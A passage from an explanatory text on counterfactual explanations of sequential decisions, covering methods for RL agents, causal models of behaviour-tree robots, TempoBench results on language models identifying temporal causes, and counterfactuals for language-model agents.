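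Since this method does not start from an observed run, it needs no assumption about unobserved randomness. Its claims are about what would happen under a new policy, so one could test them by running that policy. But "give up 14% of the time" is odd advice for one client and makes more sense as a target for the bank's whole procedure.

Here is how these methods compare:

| Method | Measure of closeness | Test of validity |
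|---|---|---|
| Best outcome within a budget | at most k changed actions | expected reward under the Gumbel-max model |
| Budget with influence | at most k changed actions, and contact with the observed run | expected reward under the Gumbel-max model |
| Smallest sufficient change | fewest changed actions | lowest expected reward across the admitted causal models |
| Closest policy | number, average and size of changes to the policy | probability of the bad outcome, computed from the MDP |
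| PCFTL | none, since the user names the new policy | sampling from the Gumbel-max model |

All of these tests run in a model of the environment. For an agent trained in a simulator, one could instead save the simulator's random numbers and reuse them in a second run with different actions. This removes the need to guess the random numbers, though the simulator's code still determines which event each number controls after an action changes.

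The methods also explain outcomes rather than the policy's choices. In the 2026 experiments by Lally and colleagues, the observed agent took a random action half the time, so there was no reasoning to explain. If several agents act, we may also want to know through which of them a changed action would have affected the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* assigns each agent and each state variable a share of the total effect.

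### Robots with behaviour trees

A robot's choices are easier to explain if they follow explicit rules, which are often written as a behaviour tree. The robot regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the root of the tree towards its leaves, which either check a condition or carry out an action. Each node returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children from left to right until one fails, and a fallback node runs them until one succeeds.

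*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a robot that runs a memory exercise. The robot shows the user a sequence of symbols to repeat. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the task, and a caregiver asks why it did not show the sequence again. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have shown the sequence again if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

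A simple tree with this behaviour has a fallback node with two children. The left child is a sequence that checks that frustration is at most 0.7 and then repeats the symbols. The right child ends the task. If frustration is 0.8, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node runs the right child.

Love and colleagues automatically turn such a tree into a causal model. The tree's structure determines how the nodes affect each other, and the designers supply what they know about the environment and which facts each node uses. To answer "why A and not B?", the program intervenes on the model's variables and searches for changes that lead to B. The robot also saves snapshots of its past states and ticks, so a caregiver can ask a follow-up question about an earlier moment, such as why the frustration level had risen.

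They define an explanation as a reason for A paired with a change that rules out the reason and brings about B. The definition does not require the change to be as small as possible, so "If the level had been 0.1" would also qualify, although the caregiver would learn much less from it about where the limit lies.

They tested the method on a range of simulated trees, including one for the memory exercise, and report that it gave correct explanations in real time. It was faster and more often correct than a language model given the same kind of question. They also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and trustworthy than template-based ones. The method's explanations are correct only relative to the causal model. If the designers have misdescribed what affects the user's frustration, the explanations will contain the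 same mistake.

### Can language models identify temporal causes?

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the causes of an output on a trace. The models received a complete description of a small machine and a record of its inputs and outputs. In one task they simulated the machine step by step, and in the other they listed the smallest set of inputs that guaranteed a particular output.

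In one example, a program manages proposed code changes. On day 1, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the program moves the change to review. On day 2, the tests fail and nobody approves, and the program puts the change on hold. But once a change is in review, the program puts it on hold whatever the inputs are, so a correct explanation of the hold lists both inputs for day 1 and neither for day 2.

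Holzer and colleagues evaluated five models on 1,500 problems, one of them in two modes. These are the shares of steps that three of them got right:

| Model | Simulating the machine | Identifying the causes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 4.0% |

In more than 94% of the errors about causes, the models listed inputs that made no difference (overspecification). The prompts had explained the counterfactual test in detail, so unclear instructions do not explain these errors well. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so the scores are lower bounds. Stronger models have also appeared since, so the type of error is probably more informative than the percentages.

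The benchmark's correct answers, labeled "necessary" inputs, are closer to minimal sufficient reasons. An output can have several such reasons, as with Suzy's and Billy's throws. Accepting every correct alternative changed no score by more than 2.6 points, so this hardly affects the results.

The skill seems learnable. After training on such problems, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters closed much of the gap and sometimes matched or beat far larger ones. One of them also gained 19.6 points on the hardest questions in another causal benchmark. Holzer and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

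A language model can also be the agent whose decision needs explaining. Suppose a model screens applications and writes a rejection letter, and we want to know what it would have written to an applicant in sales. Keeping the random choice behind each word fixed could preserve incidental wording instead of the decision. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) works with an abstraction of the text, which here could be "offer" or "rejection". The method infers the random factors behind the abstraction, determines what the abstraction would have been in the changed situation, and then generates a matching text.

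The screening model might instead explain its own decision by saying, "I would have made an offer if you had applied in sales." To test this, we can change the application to sales and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If it now makes an offer, the statement is correct. To test whether the change is minimal, we also have to try every smaller change, as with the unnecessary parts of an explanation in the hiring system. TempoBench cannot replace such a test, because a model could find every cause in a machine whose rules are in the prompt and still be wrong about its own decisions, for which it has no such description.
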